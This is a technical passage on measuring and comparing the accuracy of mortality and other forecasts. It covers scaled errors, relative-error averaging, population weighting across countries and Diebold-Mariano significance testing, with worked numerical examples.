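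Very few Australians reached 101 in the early decades, so the recorded death rates at those ages were erratic. Lee-Carter gives each age its own slope. If chance makes the log death rate at one age appear to rise, extending that slope for 30 years can produce an implausible rate. The age-period-cohort, Cairns-Blake-Dowd, Plat and extrapolative models are less vulnerable because they share or smooth trends across ages. This probably explains much of their advantage in forecasting death rates.

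Without those five age groups, the Cairns-Blake-Dowd model has an MAE of 0.043 for forecasts 30 years ahead, the highest of the nine models. The four versions of Lee-Carter have MAEs between 0.022 and 0.031. The Cairns-Blake-Dowd model's apparent advantage over Lee-Carter therefore comes entirely from men aged 101 and over.

Mortality after age 101 hardly affects life expectancy at birth. If 0.5% of newborns reach 101 and live another two years on average, a forecast that they all die on their 101st birthday lowers life expectancy by only 0.01 years, or about four days.

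The Plat model is weak in middle age. For men in their early fifties, its errors 30 years ahead are about two to three times those of the original Lee-Carter model. Its average error at age 53 is 0.0062. If 93% of newborns reach 53 and can expect another 28 years, an error of that size at this one age changes life expectancy by 0.93 × 28 × 0.0062 = 0.16 years, or about two months. But it adds less than 0.0001 to the MAE over all ages.

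Plat does much better for women than for men, with the lowest error in women's life expectancy of the nine single models. An average over both sexes would hide this difference. Plat's forecasts of total deaths 30 years ahead were poor, with an average error of 22.9%. Grossman and Wilson attribute this partly to errors for women aged 22 to 58. The errors for middle-aged men probably contributed too.

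The age-period-cohort model's success is harder to explain. Grossman and Wilson suggest that it benefits from including birth-year effects, but the Plat model includes these too. It may also do well because it applies much the same pace of improvement to all ages. When child mortality is falling fast, this makes the forecasts for older people more optimistic, which turned out to be right after 1970. The errors by age fit this explanation. Thirty years ahead, the model is the worst of the nine for boys under ten and the best for men over 50 at nearly every age.

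Errors in forecast death rates partly cancel out in total deaths over time. If the forecast rates are too high, more people die early in the projection and fewer are left to die later. With constant births and no migration, the yearly number of deaths eventually equals the number of births, whatever the death rates. An accurate forecast of total deaths many years ahead is therefore weak evidence that the forecast death rates are right.

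### Biases that cancel between starting years

In *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, Clark tested life expectancy forecasts up to 15 years ahead in many countries. As mentioned earlier, the forecasts were only 0.35 years too high on average, but the bias differed greatly between starting years.

| Starting year | Number of tests | MAE, in years | Average error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 194 | 1.34 | 0.18 too high |
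| 1970 | 251 | 1.91 | 1.69 too high |
| 1980 | 312 | 1.94 | 1.88 too high |
| 1990 | 483 | 1.38 | 0.16 too low |
| 2000 | 443 | 1.31 | 0.96 too low |
| 2010 | 251 | 0.73 | 0.53 too high |
| All | 1,934 | 1.44 | 0.35 too high |

For the forecasts from 1980, the bias is almost as large as the MAE, so nearly all of the error came from forecasts that were too high. The forecasts from 2000 were mostly too low, so subtracting 0.35 years to correct for the overall bias would have made them worse.

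Clark attributes the large errors in forecasts starting in 1970 and 1980 to the difficulty of forecasting while mortality was improving fastest. But unexpectedly fast improvement would make life expectancy forecasts too low, and these were too high. A more likely cause is that life expectancy stagnated or fell in the Soviet Union and parts of eastern Europe during those years. The method takes 80% of each country's long-run trend from the average of all countries, so it would have forecast improvements there that did not happen.

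The overall figure also depends on how many tests each starting year contributes. Clark required at least 30 years of earlier data, which excludes many countries from the early tests, and left out exceptional years such as 2020. If the six starting years counted equally, the bias would be 0.53 years instead of 0.35, and the MAE would still be 1.44.

Leaving out exceptional years shows more clearly how accuracy changes with the horizon in ordinary times. But the resulting errors are smaller than a user should expect, because nobody forecasting from 2010 could have known which years to leave out.

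Clark's method and Hyndman-Ullah had nearly the same overall MAE, but Hyndman-Ullah was more accurate for forecasts starting in 1970 and 1980, while Clark's method was more accurate for those starting in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Either method could have had the lower overall MAE with a different mix of starting years.

### Levels and changes

A forecaster can state the same forecasts as levels ("life expectancy will be 82 in two years") or as yearly changes ("it will rise by 0.2 next year and 0.1 the year after"). Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, showed that this choice can reverse a ranking of forecasts by MSE.

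One year ahead, the choice makes no difference. The latest actual value is known, so an error of 0.3 in next year's level is also an error of 0.3 in next year's change. For the second year, the error in the change is the second year's error in the level minus the first year's. Suppose two models have these errors:

| | Level, year 1 | Level, year 2 | Change, year 1 | Change, year 2 | MSE of levels | MSE of changes |
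|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

B is more accurate on levels and A is more accurate on changes. A makes one mistake at the start and then predicts every later change correctly, like a mortality model that starts from the wrong rates but has the right trend. Scoring levels counts that mistake again every year, while scoring changes counts it once.

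Rankings can also change when the forecasts are combined into another quantity, such as the gap between women's and men's life expectancy. In Clark's results, the two methods had nearly the same MAE for life expectancy itself, but the MAE for the gap was 0.60 years with Clark's method and 0.84 with Hyndman-Ullah. Hyndman-Ullah forecasts each sex separately, so its errors for men and women need not be similar.

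Clements and Hendry proposed a measure that gives the same result for levels and changes. For two years, let a and b be the MSEs of the levels in each year, and let c be the average product of the two errors. The measure is the determinant

ab − c²

For changes, the first year's MSE is still a, the second year's is a + b − 2c, and the average product is c − a. The determinant is then

a(a + b − 2c) − (c − a)² = ab − c²

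so the ranking cannot depend on which version the researcher scores. With more years, the measure is the determinant of a larger table of average products.

However, if a model's errors in the two years are always equal, then a, b and c are equal too and the determinant is zero, the same as for a perfect forecast. Errors in mortality forecasts tend to persist from year to year, so this problem can arise in practice. The determinant is also zero for every model when there are too few starting years for the number of horizons, as in the Australian study, which had 30 horizons and only five starting years. Hendry and Martinez (2017) developed a version for cases with few forecast errors.

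A reply, *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objected that consistency between levels and changes is only one of the properties a measure needs, and that earlier studies had found the MSE unsuitable for comparing methods. A measure's dependence on levels or changes need not be a flaw for someone who knows which quantity matters. A pension fund that pays people for life needs the right level of mortality, and a model that gets only the yearly changes right could leave it short of money every year.

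## Averaging over countries or series: scaled errors, ratios and population weights

Most comparisons of forecasting methods cover many countries or products, so researchers have to decide how much each should count. The largest series dominate an ordinary MSE. Suppose two models both forecast deaths in a large country, which has 600,000 a year, and a small one, which has 2,000.

| | Error, large country | Error, small country | MAE | MSE |
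|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12,000 (2%) | 20 (1%) | 6,010 | 72.0 million |
| Model B | 11,400 (1.9%) | 400 (20%) | 5,900 | 65.1 million |

B has the lower MAE and MSE, although its error in the small country is 20 times A's. In the MAE, a 1% error in the large country counts 300 times as much as a 1% error in the small one, and in the MSE it counts 90,000 times as much.

This problem distorted one reading of the 1982 M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Arnold Zellner later named a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. As *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* recounts, Chris Chatfield showed in 1988 that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings.

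Armstrong and Collopy also tested how well rankings carry over from one set of series to another. They drew samples of about 20 series from the same competition, ranked at least 11 methods on each, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between samples was 0.20 for the RMSE, 0.50 for the MAPE, and 0.70 for the share of series on which a method beats a "no change" forecast, which repeats the last known value. For forecasts one year ahead, they estimated that the RMSE would need 170 series to rank methods as reliably as this share does with 18. But the share is more stable partly because it ignores the size of the errors.

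### From relative errors to the MASE

Percentage errors put all series on the same scale but fail when actual values are at or near zero. Armstrong and Collopy proposed dividing each error by the error of the no-change forecast instead. If the last known value is 105, the forecast is 120 and the actual value is 115, the relative error is 5/10, or 0.5.

This also fails if the series does not change, because the no-change forecast then has zero error and the ratio is infinite. Armstrong and Collopy replaced ratios above 10 with 10 and ratios below 0.01 with 0.01.

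*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) introduced the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to avoid such repairs. It divides every error by the average error that the no-change forecast would have made on the past data. For past values y₁ to yₙ, this average is

Q = [|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|] / (n − 1)

and for h forecast errors,

MASE = (1/h) Σ |eⱼ| / Q

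Suppose a small town recorded 50, 54, 52, 58 and 54 deaths in the past five years. The yearly changes were 4, 2, 6 and 4 in size, so their average, Q, is 4. If the forecasts for the next two years are 54 and 56 and the actual numbers are 56 and 60, the errors are 2 and 4. The scaled errors are 0.5 and 1, and the MASE is 0.75. A country with 1,000 times as many deaths, and forecasts 1,000 times as high, would have the same MASE.

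Hyndman and Koehler illustrated their argument with three real series: one from the M3 competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. They forecast each series with four simple methods: the average of past values, the no-change forecast, and two kinds of exponential smoothing.

Zeros in the Disney and lubricant series rule out percentage errors. The M3 series has no zeros, but it repeats the same value in consecutive months or years, which made relative errors infinite. None of the measures that earlier authors had recommended for comparing series worked on all three. The MASE did, because Q is zero only if every past value is the same. Hyndman and Koehler stress that these series are not unusual, and they propose the MASE as the standard measure. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports them because the MASE also suits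 the standard tests for comparing forecasts.

### Reading a MASE

A MASE below 1 means the method's mean absolute error was smaller than that of the one-step no-change forecast in the training years. It does not mean the method beat the no-change forecast in the test years, which may have been more or less volatile.

The horizon matters too. If life expectancy rises by exactly 0.2 years every year, Q is 0.2. A forecast 20 years ahead that misses by one year has a scaled error of 5. That looks poor, but the no-change forecast would miss by four years and have a scaled error of 20.

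What counts as a good score also differs between series. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a series is a random walk, no method can beat the no-change forecast except by luck. A one-step MASE of 1 is therefore about as good as possible for a random walk, but poor for a series with a steady trend.

The divisor depends on the past, so two series with identical forecasts and identical outcomes can have different scores, as *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) notes. Suppose life expectancy in two countries usually changes by 0.25 years a year, but the second country's data go back far enough to include an epidemic that lowered it by ten years and a full recovery the year after. Over 100 yearly changes, Q is 0.25 in the first country and 0.445 in the second, so the same forecast error gives a scaled error 44% smaller in the second. An average over countries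 therefore gives less weight to those with long or violent histories. Starting all the histories in the same year, such as 1950, reduces this problem.

### Arithmetic averages of ratios

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, raise two objections to the MASE. They first show that it is an average of ratios. If series i has nᵢ forecasts and rᵢ is the model's MAE divided by Q for that series, then

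MASE = Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ

An arithmetic average treats ratios above and below 1 unevenly. Halving the benchmark's error lowers the ratio by 0.5, while doubling it raises the ratio by 1. A model that does each once, on two series of equal length, appears worse than the benchmark. The same happens if the two models swap places:

| | First series | Second series | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
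| A's error ÷ B's error | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B's error ÷ A's error | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean, A is 25% worse than B and B is 25% worse than A. The geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 in both cases.

Davydenko and Fildes call this a bias in favour of the benchmark. Whether it is one depends on how much the errors matter on each series. If an error of 1 matters equally on both series and B's errors are 1 and 1, A's errors of 2 and 0.5 add up to 2.5 against B's 2, so A really is 25% worse. If B's errors are instead 1 and 4 and A's are 2 and 2, A is better, with a total of 4 against 5. The ratios are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from any average of them which model has the lower total error.

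The bias also matters less when neither of the models is the benchmark. The MASE then gives each series a weight proportional to 1/Q, for both models alike. Changing the benchmark changes these weights and can change the ranking. With a geometric mean it cannot. For any benchmark C and m series,

(Π Aᵢ/Cᵢ)^(1/m) ÷ (Π Bᵢ/Cᵢ)^(1/m) = (Π Aᵢ/Bᵢ)^(1/m)

where Π means the product over all series, and Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ are the errors on series i. The benchmark cancels.

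Their second objection is that a small divisor can produce a huge ratio, most often in short series. Suppose a model has a MASE of 0.8 on each of 99 series. In the hundredth, past values hardly varied, so Q is only 0.1, and an average error of 5 gives a ratio of 50. The overall MASE becomes 1.29, which makes the model look worse than the benchmark even though it was better on 99% of the series. The geometric mean would rise only from 0.80 to 0.83.

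### A weighted geometric mean

Davydenko and Fildes recommend dividing the model's MAE by a benchmark's MAE over the same test period, and then taking a weighted geometric mean of these ratios:

average relative MAE = exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ)

If a model halves the benchmark's error on a series with 30 forecasts and doubles it on one with 10, the geometric mean of the error ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts, is exp[(30 ln 0.5 + 10 ln 2)/40], or 0.71. By this measure, the model's error is 29% lower on average.

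They tried this on data from a European maker of household and personal care products. A computer program forecast monthly demand for 412 products, and the company's experts changed 4,779 of the forecasts. The question was whether the changes helped.

| | Raised forecasts: before | Raised: after | Lowered forecasts: before | Lowered: after | All changes: before | All: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
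| MAPE, without the most extreme 2% | 31.0% | 40.6% | 48.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| Median percentage error | 25.5% | 20.7% | 23.9% | 17.3% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The experts made the forecasts worse overall as measured by the MAPE, but better by the other three measures. The MASE fell by 6% and the average relative MAE by 10%. These two differ mainly on the forecasts the experts raised, where the MASE did not improve and the average relative MAE improved by 4%. Davydenko and Fildes consider the MASE figures too unstable for firm conclusions because the scaled errors include some extreme values. Their own measure, the average relative MAE, changed only from 0.90 to 0.89 when they left out the most extreme 5% of series at each end.

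The geometric mean can be used only if the MAE is above zero on every series, for both the model and the benchmark. It can also mislead when each series has only a few forecasts. With only one forecast per series, it compares single errors and favours methods that are usually very close but occasionally far off. In an example from Davydenko and Fildes, two methods have the same expected squared error, but one has more small errors and more huge ones. The geometric mean of the ratios of single errors is 0.69 in that method's favour. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, say that the distortion is usually negligible with more than five forecasts per series.

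In a geometric mean, one excellent result can outweigh many poor ones. If a model's error is 50% higher than the benchmark's on ten series and 99% lower on an eleventh, the geometric mean of the error ratios is 0.95, so the model appears 5% better. To limit this effect, *fev-bench* replaces ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100. The ranking is then independent of the benchmark only if no ratio reaches these limits.

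*This Time is Different* (2025) tests forecasting models on measurements from computer systems. Some of these series stay constant for long stretches, so a model can have an error of exactly zero. The paper therefore uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a small constant to every value before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. Other series are so flat that dividing by a simple forecast's error would give enormous values, so the paper reports unscaled errors and an ordinary average for them.

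Recent benchmarks often combine the two approaches. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) adds up a model's MASE over all the test periods of a dataset, divides by the same sum for a seasonal no-change forecast, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over datasets. If a dataset has one series and one test period, Q cancels and the ratio is the model's MAE divided by the MAE of the seasonal no-change forecast, as Davydenko and Fildes recommend.

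Even a perfectly stable ratio doesn't reflect how much error there was to remove. Armstrong and Collopy note that cutting an error from 40 to 20 gives the same ratio as cutting it from 10 to 5, and for this reason they consider relative errors unsuitable for most management decisions.

### Iceland and the choice between two methods

Errors in life expectancy are measured in years in every country, so a study can average them without scaling. How the countries are weighted can still change which method ranks first, as Shang and colleagues' results show. For their 30 one-year-ahead forecasts in each of 14 countries, they report both a simple average over countries and an average weighted by 2004 population, and they base their conclusions on the weighted average.

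For women's life expectancy, the two leading methods were Lee-Miller and the version of Hyndman-Ullah that gives recent years more weight. Their MAEs, in years, were:

| | Lee-Miller | Hyndman-Ullah, recent years weighted | Country's share of the population weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.253 | 0.240 | 6.2% |
| Canada | 0.111 | 0.101 | 9.9% |
| Denmark | 0.246 | 0.200 | 1.7% |
| England | 0.171 | 0.144 | 16.6% |
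| Finland | 0.211 | 0.216 | 1.6% |
| France | 0.186 | 0.154 | 19.1% |
| Iceland | 0.869 | 1.393 | 0.1% |
| Italy | 0.184 | 0.171 | 18.3% |
| Netherlands | 0.177 | 0.172 | 5.1% |
| Norway | 0.181 | 0.206 | 1.4% |
| Scotland | 0.242 | 0.231 | 1.6% |
| Spain | 0.194 | 0.181 | 13.3% |
| Sweden | 0.185 | 0.206 | 2.8% |
| Switzerland | 0.180 | 0.188 | 2.3% |

Several reasonable summaries of these figures disagree:

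| | Lee-Miller | Hyndman-Ullah, recent years weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | **0.242** | 0.272 |
| Simple average without Iceland | 0.194 | **0.185** |
| Population-weighted average | 0.183 | **0.167** |
| Median | **0.186** | 0.194 |
| Geometric mean | 0.212 | **0.210** |
| Countries with the lower error | 5 | **9** |

Lee-Miller's lead on the simple average comes entirely from Iceland, where its error is 0.524 years lower than Hyndman-Ullah's. Summed over the other 13 countries, Hyndman-Ullah's errors are 0.111 years lower. If those 13 countries are weighted equally, Hyndman-Ullah comes first as long as Iceland's weight is less than about a fifth of any other country's.

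The size of Iceland's error does not affect the median, but Lee-Miller still has the better median, even though Hyndman-Ullah is better in nine countries. This can happen because each method's median is taken separately, and the middle values belong to different countries.

Averaging ratios produces the contradiction described above. Hyndman-Ullah's error divided by Lee-Miller's averages 1.004 over the 14 countries, and Lee-Miller's divided by Hyndman-Ullah's averages 1.024, so each method looks slightly worse when the other is the benchmark. The geometric mean of the first ratio is 0.989, which puts Hyndman-Ullah ahead by about 1%.

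For men, Lee-Miller has the lower error in all three comparisons, with 0.237 against 0.354 years on the simple average, 0.179 against 0.254 on the weighted average and 0.190 against 0.264 without Iceland.

### Why Iceland is different

Shang and colleagues call Iceland a clear outlier in accuracy. Its population was under 300,000, so its life expectancy varied more by chance from year to year. But chance explains only part of the error. Shang and colleagues also extended the past trend in life expectancy as a straight line, without using death rates by age. Fitted to data from 1950, this method had an MAE of 0.500 years for Icelandic women and almost no bias. The Hyndman-Ullah forecasts had an MAE of 1.393 years and were 1.374 years too low on average, so nearly all of the error was in one direction.

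A likely cause is that in a given year there are many ages at which no Icelandic woman died. The actual life expectancy reflects those zero rates, but a model of log death rates cannot produce a zero, so its forecast rates tend to be too high and its life expectancy too low. If so, the Icelandic result shows a weakness of the method in small populations, which matters when forecasting for Malta or a single county but can be ignored for France.

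Iceland also affects the comparison with the straight line. Shang and colleagues' claim that Hyndman-Ullah beats the straight line for women on every measure holds for the weighted averages, where its MAE is 0.167 years against 0.179 for the line. On the simple average, the straight line from 1950 is clearly better, at 0.212 years against 0.272.

Averages of signed errors are even more sensitive, because errors in different countries can offset each other. On the simple average, the Booth-Maindonald-Smith method was the least biased for women's life expectancy, with forecasts only 0.009 years too high. Its forecasts were 0.085 years too high on average in the 13 countries other than Iceland, but its forecasts for Iceland were 0.978 years too low, which offset nearly all of this.

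### Countries, people or money

A simple average over countries treats each country as a separate trial of the method. This suits a researcher who wants to know how the method would probably perform in a country outside the study, if that country resembles those studied. A statistical office in a small country would learn more from the results for Denmark, Finland and Norway than from any average over all 14. Equal weights also make the result depend on how people are divided into countries. This study counts Scotland and England separately, so each Scot has about ten times the weight of each English person.

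Population weights give every person the same influence. They suit an organisation whose costs depend on the number of people affected, such as an insurer whose customers are spread across these countries in proportion to population. But England, France, Italy and Spain then have 67% of the weight, so a method could forecast badly in most of the smaller countries and still rank first.

A population-weighted average of errors is also not the error for the combined population. If a forecast is one year too high in France and one year too low in Italy, the weighted MAE for the two countries is one year, but the errors nearly cancel in their joint life expectancy. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) shows how much this can matter in forecasts of purchases on an online marketplace. The company's existing method ranked second of 19 on total purchases but 17th on purchases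 by individual buyers. Weighting the buyers by how much they bought did little to close the gap, moving the existing method only from 23rd to 20th in a ranking of 25 methods. A user who needs the total should therefore score forecasts of the total.

Forecasters can also weight series by the money at stake. The M5 competition, on retail sales at Walmart, scored forecasts with a squared version of the MASE and weighted each series by its sales in dollars. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) describes the weights, which were split equally among 12 levels of detail, from single products in single shops up to total sales. A pension company could likewise weight each country by the amount it pays in pensions there each year.

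Weighting every series equally makes most sense in a benchmark of general-purpose methods, where nobody knows which series future users will have. The result still depends on which series the organisers collected. If 900 of 1,000 series are retail sales, an equally weighted average mostly measures skill at forecasting retail sales. Averaging within each type of series and then across types prevents this, but gives a series from a rare type more influence than one from a common type.

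## Whether a difference in average error is more than chance

In the last section's comparison for women, Lee-Miller led Hyndman-Ullah by 0.030 years on the simple average over 14 countries, but Hyndman-Ullah led by 0.009 years when Iceland was left out. If each country counts as an independent trial, the standard errors of these leads are 0.038 and 0.006 years, so the leads are 0.8 and 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they call a difference statistically significant, which means that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. Both leads fall short of that, so neither ranking has good evidence behind it.

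### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts in 1995. It works with any loss, such as the absolute or squared error. Suppose two models forecast life expectancy two years ahead, with a new forecast every year for ten years. Their absolute errors, in weeks, are:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
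| Model A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Model B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The MAE is 8.5 weeks for A and 6.5 for B. The test has four steps:

1. Take the difference in loss in each year, as in the bottom row.
2. Average the differences, which gives 2.
3. Estimate how much this average would vary by chance. The deviations from 2 are 2, 3, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, 2, −2 and −3, and the average of their squares is 3.8. Multiplying each deviation by the next one, adding up the nine products and dividing by 10 gives 1.5, the covariance between neighbouring years. The long-run variance is 3.8 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.8, and the standard error is √(6.8/10) = 0.82.
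4. Divide the average by the standard error, which gives 2.43.

If the models are equally accurate and there are many years, this statistic has a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

The covariance matters because the forecasts overlap. A shock in year 5 affects the errors of both a forecast for year 5 made in year 3 and a forecast for year 6 made in year 4. For forecasts h years ahead, the usual formula therefore includes the covariances between years up to h − 1 apart. Ignoring the covariance here would have given 3.24 instead of 2.43.

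Ten years are too few for the normal distribution to be accurate. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

where n is the number of forecasts, and comparing the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the factor is 0.85 and the statistic falls to 2.06. The threshold rises to 2.26, so the difference is no longer significant. Twenty years with the same average and variances would give 3.17 against a threshold of 2.09. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning models of inflation with a traditional one, applies this correction even with more than 200 forecasts.

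A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally accurate. To show that the MAE and the MSE really rank the models differently, a researcher would need to find that one model has a significantly lower MAE and the other a significantly lower MSE.

The statistic also doesn't measure how useful a model's lead is. If a model is ahead by 1, 2, 1 and 2 in four years, the uncorrected statistic, ignoring covariances, is 6.0. If it is ahead by 1, 2, 1 and 10, the average lead is larger but the statistic falls to 1.9. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes that the test treats unusually large gains and unusually large losses alike, because both increase the variance.

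### Few forecasts and lasting differences

At long horizons the usual formula can fail because the estimated variance can be negative. With deviations of 1, −1, 1 and −1 and a horizon of two years, the formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.75, or −0.5. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six periods ahead. The estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but then every difference with a negative estimate counts as significant. Other ways of estimating the variance cannot give a negative result, and Harvey and colleagues recommend one by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone.

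The test also assumes that the difference in one year is only weakly related to the difference many years later. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated 50 periods in which one forecast was always off by a constant and the other ignored a changing influence on the outcome. The more slowly that influence changed, the longer one forecast stayed more accurate before the other overtook it. The table shows how often a version of the test that allows for little correlation over time found a significant difference.

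| Correlation of the influence from one period to the next | Forecasts equally accurate | One forecast more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 58.3% |
| 0.8 | 17.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 35.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.95 | 55.6% | 53.0% |

At correlations of 0.9 and above, the test found a difference slightly more often when there was none than when there was one. Allowing for as much correlation as possible reduced the false alarm rate at 0.9 to 18%, but the test then detected the real difference only 12% of the time.

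Mortality forecasts from a single starting year are likely to have this problem, because one model's error often grows steadily relative to the other's. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the standard test can also miss real differences if the average difference changes over time. It is safer to test one horizon at a time, with a new starting year for each forecast. This needs a long history. Grossman and Wilson's study has only five starting years, which is too few for a reliable test 30 years ahead.

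### Why 90 ages over 30 years are not 2,700 observations

The errors in a table of 90 ages and 30 years are not independent, because a single epidemic can determine which forecast is more accurate at many ages at once. A researcher who treats the 2,700 cells as independent will find almost any difference significant.

Suppose the differences in loss at any two ages in the same year have a correlation of ρ, and different years are independent. With m ages and n years, the average over the table is only as precise as an average of

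mn / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent differences. For 90 ages and 30 years this gives:

| Correlation between ages | Equivalent number of independent differences | False alarms if all 2,700 count as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 495 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 144 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 77% |

The equivalent number cannot exceed n/ρ, however many ages there are. For a correlation of 0.2, this limit is 150. Splitting years of age into months would add cells but hardly any information. Overlapping forecasts reduce the number further because they share years.

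A simple remedy is to average the differences over ages within each year and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the 30 yearly averages. If all ages move together, the yearly averages vary more, which increases the standard error. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, prove that this works with any pattern of dependence between units, such as ages or countries, if there are many periods and the correlation over time is weak. In one of their simulations, with shocks common to all units, a test designed for independent units found a difference between equally accurate forecasts 45% to 80% of the time. With yearly averages, the rate was close to the intended 5%.

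Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024) used the same approach in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* to compare OECD and IMF forecasts of economic growth. They had 551 pairs of forecasts, covering 29 countries over 19 years, but the test was based on the 19 yearly averages. They found no significant difference.

Averaging across ages before testing can hide differences between the models. If model A is better below age 50 and worse above it by the same amount, the yearly average differences in error are close to zero and the test detects no difference. The result also holds only for the age weights used. Testing each age separately is not a good alternative, because four or five of 90 ages would appear significant at the 5% level even if the models were equally accurate at every age.

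Akgun and colleagues instead propose a joint test of whether the models are equally accurate within each of a few groups, such as children, working-age adults and older people. It performed well in their simulations, which had no correlation over time. Qu and colleagues added moderate correlation, and with 50 periods the version that allows for common shocks wrongly found a difference in accuracy 25% to 57% of the time. The joint test is therefore risky for a typical mortality study, which has fewer than 50 test years.

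### Resampling whole years or countries

Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty without a formula for the variance. A researcher draws 30 years at random from the 30 test years, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference between the models, and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw must take a whole year, with all its ages, because drawing single combinations of age and year would break the correlation between ages and make the result look far too certain. To preserve correlation over time as well, the researcher can draw blocks of several consecutive years, but 30 years contain only six separate blocks of five.

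Qu and colleagues describe two tests that also use blocks. One averages the differences within each block and applies an ordinary t-test to the block averages. In the ten-year example, the two-year blocks have averages of 4.5, 2, 0.5, 3.5 and −0.5. The t-statistic is 2.17, below the threshold of 2.78 for five blocks.

The other test reverses the signs of whole blocks. If the models are equally accurate, each block was as likely to favour A as B. Of the 32 possible combinations of signs, two give a total larger in size than the actual one, so the p-value is 2/32, or 6%. Four combinations, including the actual one, give a total of the same size, and counting them would raise the p-value to 19%. With only five blocks, the p-value can take only a few values.

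Resampling countries instead tests whether the result would hold in another set of similar countries. For the Lee-Miller and Hyndman-Ullah figures, a random draw of 14 countries, with repeats allowed, leaves out Iceland 35% of the time. Lee-Miller is ahead in nearly all the draws with Iceland and Hyndman-Ullah in nearly all those without it. Lee-Miller is therefore ahead in about two-thirds of all draws, which is weak evidence that it is the better method.

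Booth and colleagues also treated countries as the units in their significance tests, which avoids counting every age and year as a separate trial. But countries aren't fully independent either. A pandemic hits most of them in the same year, so resampling countries understates the uncertainty about future years.

### Error measures that do not suit the test

The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the average of many losses is roughly normally distributed, which requires the losses to have a finite variance. In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Philip Hans Franses argues that squared, absolute and scaled errors meet this condition, but that percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to a no-change forecast do not.

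Scaled errors have the same property as absolute errors, because the MASE divides every error in a series by the same number. For a single series, that number cancels in the test statistic, so the MAE and the MASE give the same test result.

The other three divide by a number that changes with each forecast and can come close to zero. Suppose actual values are spread around zero. An actual value within 0.01 of zero is a tenth as likely as one within 0.1, but the percentage error can be ten times larger. Each further tenfold step towards zero adds about as much to the expected error as the one before, so the expected error is infinite, and so is the variance.

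Franses tested this with outcomes that depended equally on two influences. Each of two models used only one of them, so the models were equally accurate. Franses generated 1,000 forecasts from each model, computed the test statistic for each of the six losses, and repeated this 10,000 times. The statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but its distribution was far from normal for the other three losses.

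Franses's simulated outcomes averaged zero, which is the worst case for percentage errors. Life expectancy never comes near zero, so its percentage errors meet the test's conditions about as easily as its absolute errors do. The symmetric percentage error of a positive quantity cannot exceed 200%, so its variance is always finite. Franses's version can become arbitrarily large only because the simulated values and forecasts can have opposite signs. The warning does apply to percentage errors in numbers of deaths, which can be zero, and to errors relative to a no-change forecast, which can be almost exactly right in any series. Squared errors can also fail the test's conditions, since their variance depends on the fourth power of the errors and a few extreme years can dominate it.

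### Whether a ranking holds for new series

A measure is reliable if it ranks methods similarly on new data. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, described in the last section, reported an early test of this on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy divided each set into five groups and calculated the rank correlation for all ten pairs of groups.

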